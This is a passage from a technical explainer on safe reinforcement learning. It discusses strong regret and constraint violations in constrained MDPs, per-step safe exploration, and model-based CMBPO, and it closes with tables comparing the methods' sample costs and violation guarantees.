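Regret, the usual measure of performance during learning, allows the same cancellation. Reward regret adds up how far each policy's reward falls short of the best feasible reward, and a matching total does the same for how far each policy's cost exceeds the budget. In the earlier Lagrangian example, the delivery robot repeatedly took route A for one round and route B for three. Its reward was 1.5 above that of the best feasible mixture on A and 0.5 below it on B, so its reward regret over each cycle was zero. Its total excess cost was also zero, although it was over budget in a quarter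 of the rounds.

*Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) studies strong regret, which adds up reward shortfalls and excess costs without letting other rounds offset them. The delivery robot exceeds the budget by 0.3 in every fourth round, so its strong regret for cost reaches 75 after 1,000 rounds and keeps growing at the same rate.

Their algorithm adds two terms to the Lagrangian. One rewards the policy for choosing actions more randomly, and the other pulls the multiplier towards zero. With one constraint, the multiplier update becomes

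λ ← max(0, (1 − ητ)λ + η(J_c(π) − d))

where τ sets the strength of both terms. The algorithm also caps λ.

In the spring model of the oscillating cost, the factor (1 − ητ) adds a friction term, −ητ dx/dt, to the right-hand side, and this makes the oscillations die out. It also moves the resting point, so the cost settles τλ\* above the budget. A larger τ damps the oscillations faster but leaves a larger error, so Müller and colleagues choose a smaller τ for longer runs.

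An algorithm can provably keep strong regret for both reward and cost at most proportional to K^0.93 over K episodes. The share of episodes that exceed the budget by any fixed amount therefore shrinks towards zero, which ordinary regret bounds don't guarantee. But the rate is very slow. Halving the bound on the average excess takes about 20,000 times as many episodes, compared with four times as many for a bound proportional to √K.

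The theorem doesn't guarantee safety in every episode. No theorem could without further assumptions, because an agent that knows nothing about its environment can only discover that an action is unsafe by trying it.

Müller and colleagues also ran simulations on small random tasks with five states, five actions and five steps, in which reward conflicted with the constraint. The standard algorithm kept breaking the constraint throughout. Changing its learning rate made the oscillations faster or slower but no smaller. The new algorithm settled down, although the standard one had lower ordinary regret. Müller and colleagues tuned the settings by experiment, because the theorem's values would have required many more episodes to show a benefit.

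*Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (2024) later reduced strong regret to the order of √K. Zuo, Wang and He (2026) give a stronger safety guarantee in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*. Their algorithm, FlexDOME, keeps the total excess cost constant apart from logarithmic factors, so the average excess per episode falls almost in proportion to 1/K.

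FlexDOME tightens the constraint by a safety margin that starts large and shrinks as the agent learns. Under ordinary regret, the margins would only need to offset the errors in total. Under strong regret, extra caution in one episode can't make up for a violation in another, so the margin must not shrink faster than the agent's errors. This caution slows the improvement in reward. FlexDOME's strong regret for reward over K episodes grows as K^(5/6), so halving the average reward shortfall per episode takes 64 times as many episodes.

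FlexDOME's guarantee also covers the latest policy, whereas Zuo and colleagues note that the existing √K algorithms guarantee convergence only for an average of policies. All these theorems apply to problems with finitely many states and actions, and they limit each policy's expected cost, not the cost of individual episodes.

### Constraints that must hold at every step

The strict filters from Krasowski and colleagues prevent violations at every step, but they need an accurate model from the start. *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints* (Shi, Liang and Shroff, 2023) proves a similar guarantee for an agent that is still learning how its environment behaves. With high probability, the paper's algorithm, LSVI-NEW, violates no constraints at any step of any episode.

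Each transition has a safety value that must not exceed a known limit. The agent observes these values with noise, so it uses pessimistic estimates. Before each episode, it works backwards from the last step to find the allowed actions. An action is allowed only if the estimated safety value is within the limit for every possible next state, and each of those states also has an allowed action. Among the allowed actions, the agent favours those with high estimated rewards or uncertain outcomes, so it keeps exploring.

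The designer has to supply a lot of information in advance:

- a safe way to behave for a whole episode, along with its safety values
- every state that each action could lead to, though not the probabilities
- a set of features from which the agent can calculate transition probabilities and safety values as weighted sums

Without the known safe behaviour, the agent could not avoid violations in its first episode. It also needs an accurate list of possible next states. If the list wrongly includes an unsafe state, the agent may never try the best action, and if the list omits an unsafe state that is possible, the agent may enter that state. Shi and colleagues also assume that similar actions have similar rewards and consequences.

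With m features, the algorithm's regret is at most of the order of

m^1.5 H³√K / Δ

where Δ measures the spare room in the known safe behaviour. Suppose the limit is 1, the known behaviour has safety values of up to 0.7, and the safety value of an action can vary by 0.1 depending on the next state. Then Δ is 0.2. If the known behaviour reached 0.85, Δ would be 0.05 and the bound four times as large. Shi and colleagues also prove a lower bound that rises as Δ shrinks, so some dependence on the spare room is unavoidable.

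Every policy here is safe, so none can earn more reward than the best safe policy. Good episodes therefore can't offset bad ones.

Starting from known safe behaviour can limit what the agent discovers. Vignola and colleagues prove that, in a finite number of episodes, their agent finds a policy nearly as good as the best one it can reach from its initial policies through a continuous series of safe policies. If every route to a better policy passes through unsafe policies, the agent may never find it.

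### How much experience a learned model saves

The theoretical sample counts above apply to idealised tasks. For simulated robots, the best evidence that models reduce the experience needed comes from direct comparisons. *Safe Continuous Control with Constrained Model-Based Policy Optimization* (Zanger, Daaboul and Zöllner, 2021) combines CPO's policy update with an ensemble of networks that predict the robot's next state. The method, CMBPO, trains the policy on a mixture of real steps and short trajectories predicted by the networks. When the networks' predictions differ more, it uses a larger share of real data and shortens the predicted trajectories.

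CMBPO matched the returns of model-free methods with 10 to 20 times fewer environment steps. The table shows the total safety cost, in thousands, that each method accumulated before producing a policy that met the constraint and reached a set return.

| Task | CMBPO | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian | TRPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant running past walls | 18 | 527 | 422 | 385 |
| HalfCheetah behind a moving obstacle | 58 | 100 | 515 | 223 |
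| Ant running in a circle | 107 | 2,395 | 1,548 | 1,576 |

CMBPO kept to the limit slightly less well during training than the other constrained methods, but its total constraint cost was lower because training was much shorter. The model adds no computation per decision, because the robot uses only the finished policy.

The evidence is limited to three tasks, with four runs of CMBPO and two of each baseline. CMBPO also performed poorly in early tests on Safety Gym, which Zanger and colleagues attribute to incomplete observations and strong correlations between the state variables.

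More recent planners can handle these tasks, but they may still commit many violations during training. The standard budget of 25 violations per 1,000 steps allows 125,000 in a run of 5 million steps. In the 2025 Safety-Gymnasium tests, SPOWL stayed within that total on Point Goal 1 but exceeded it on Point Goal 2, even though its finished policy was far below the budget on both.

Model-free methods have also become faster at correcting violations. In the 2026 Safety-Gymnasium tests on the Point Goal task, CSPO returned within the budget in less than half the steps that PPO-Lagrangian needed. Recovery time doesn't measure how many steps either method needs to learn the task.

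Few studies report all four quantities for the same task, so any comparison has gaps. In the table below, "proved" means a theorem supports the entry under the theorem's assumptions, and "measured" means the evidence comes from experiments. "By design" means the entry follows from how the method works, and "unknown" means the studies discussed here don't settle the question.

| Method family | Environment steps to learn | Violations during learning | Violations after learning | Computation per decision |
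|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | Measured: large weights slow learning | Measured: depends on the weight | Proved: optimal policy is safe if the penalty is large enough. Measured: trained policies can still fail | By design: nothing added |
| Lagrangian multiplier | Proved: bounds for finite tasks. Measured: often millions | Proved: slow-growing total excess in finite tasks, with regularisation. Measured: cost often oscillates | Proved: a mixture of policies can meet the budget. Measured: average cost often near the budget | By design: nothing added |
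| CPO and related updates | Measured: often millions | Proved: a bound too loose to be useful. Measured: often over budget | Measured: often over budget on harder tasks | By design: nothing added |
| CPO trained with a learned model | Measured: 10 to 20 times fewer than without a model | Measured: lower total cost | Measured: within the limit on three tasks | By design: nothing added |
| Action filter with an accurate model | Unknown | Proved: none | Proved: none while the filter is in place | By design: an extra test. Unknown for large systems |
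| Learned action filter | Unknown when pre-training counts | Measured: fewer, often after unsafe pre-training | Measured: fewer, but not always zero | Measured: at least 0.26 seconds added by DILLO |
| Plan rejection in a learned model | Measured: thousands to millions | Measured: fewer with robust CEM than with penalised planners | Measured: low on average, but rarely zero | Measured: up to about 4,000 plans for robust CEM |
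| Safety in every sampled model | Proved: a finite number of episodes | Proved: expected cost stays within the budget | Proved: expected cost stays within the budget | By design: no planning needed with a trained policy |
| Per-step safe exploration | Proved: regret of order √K | Proved: none, with high probability | Proved: none, with high probability | Unknown |
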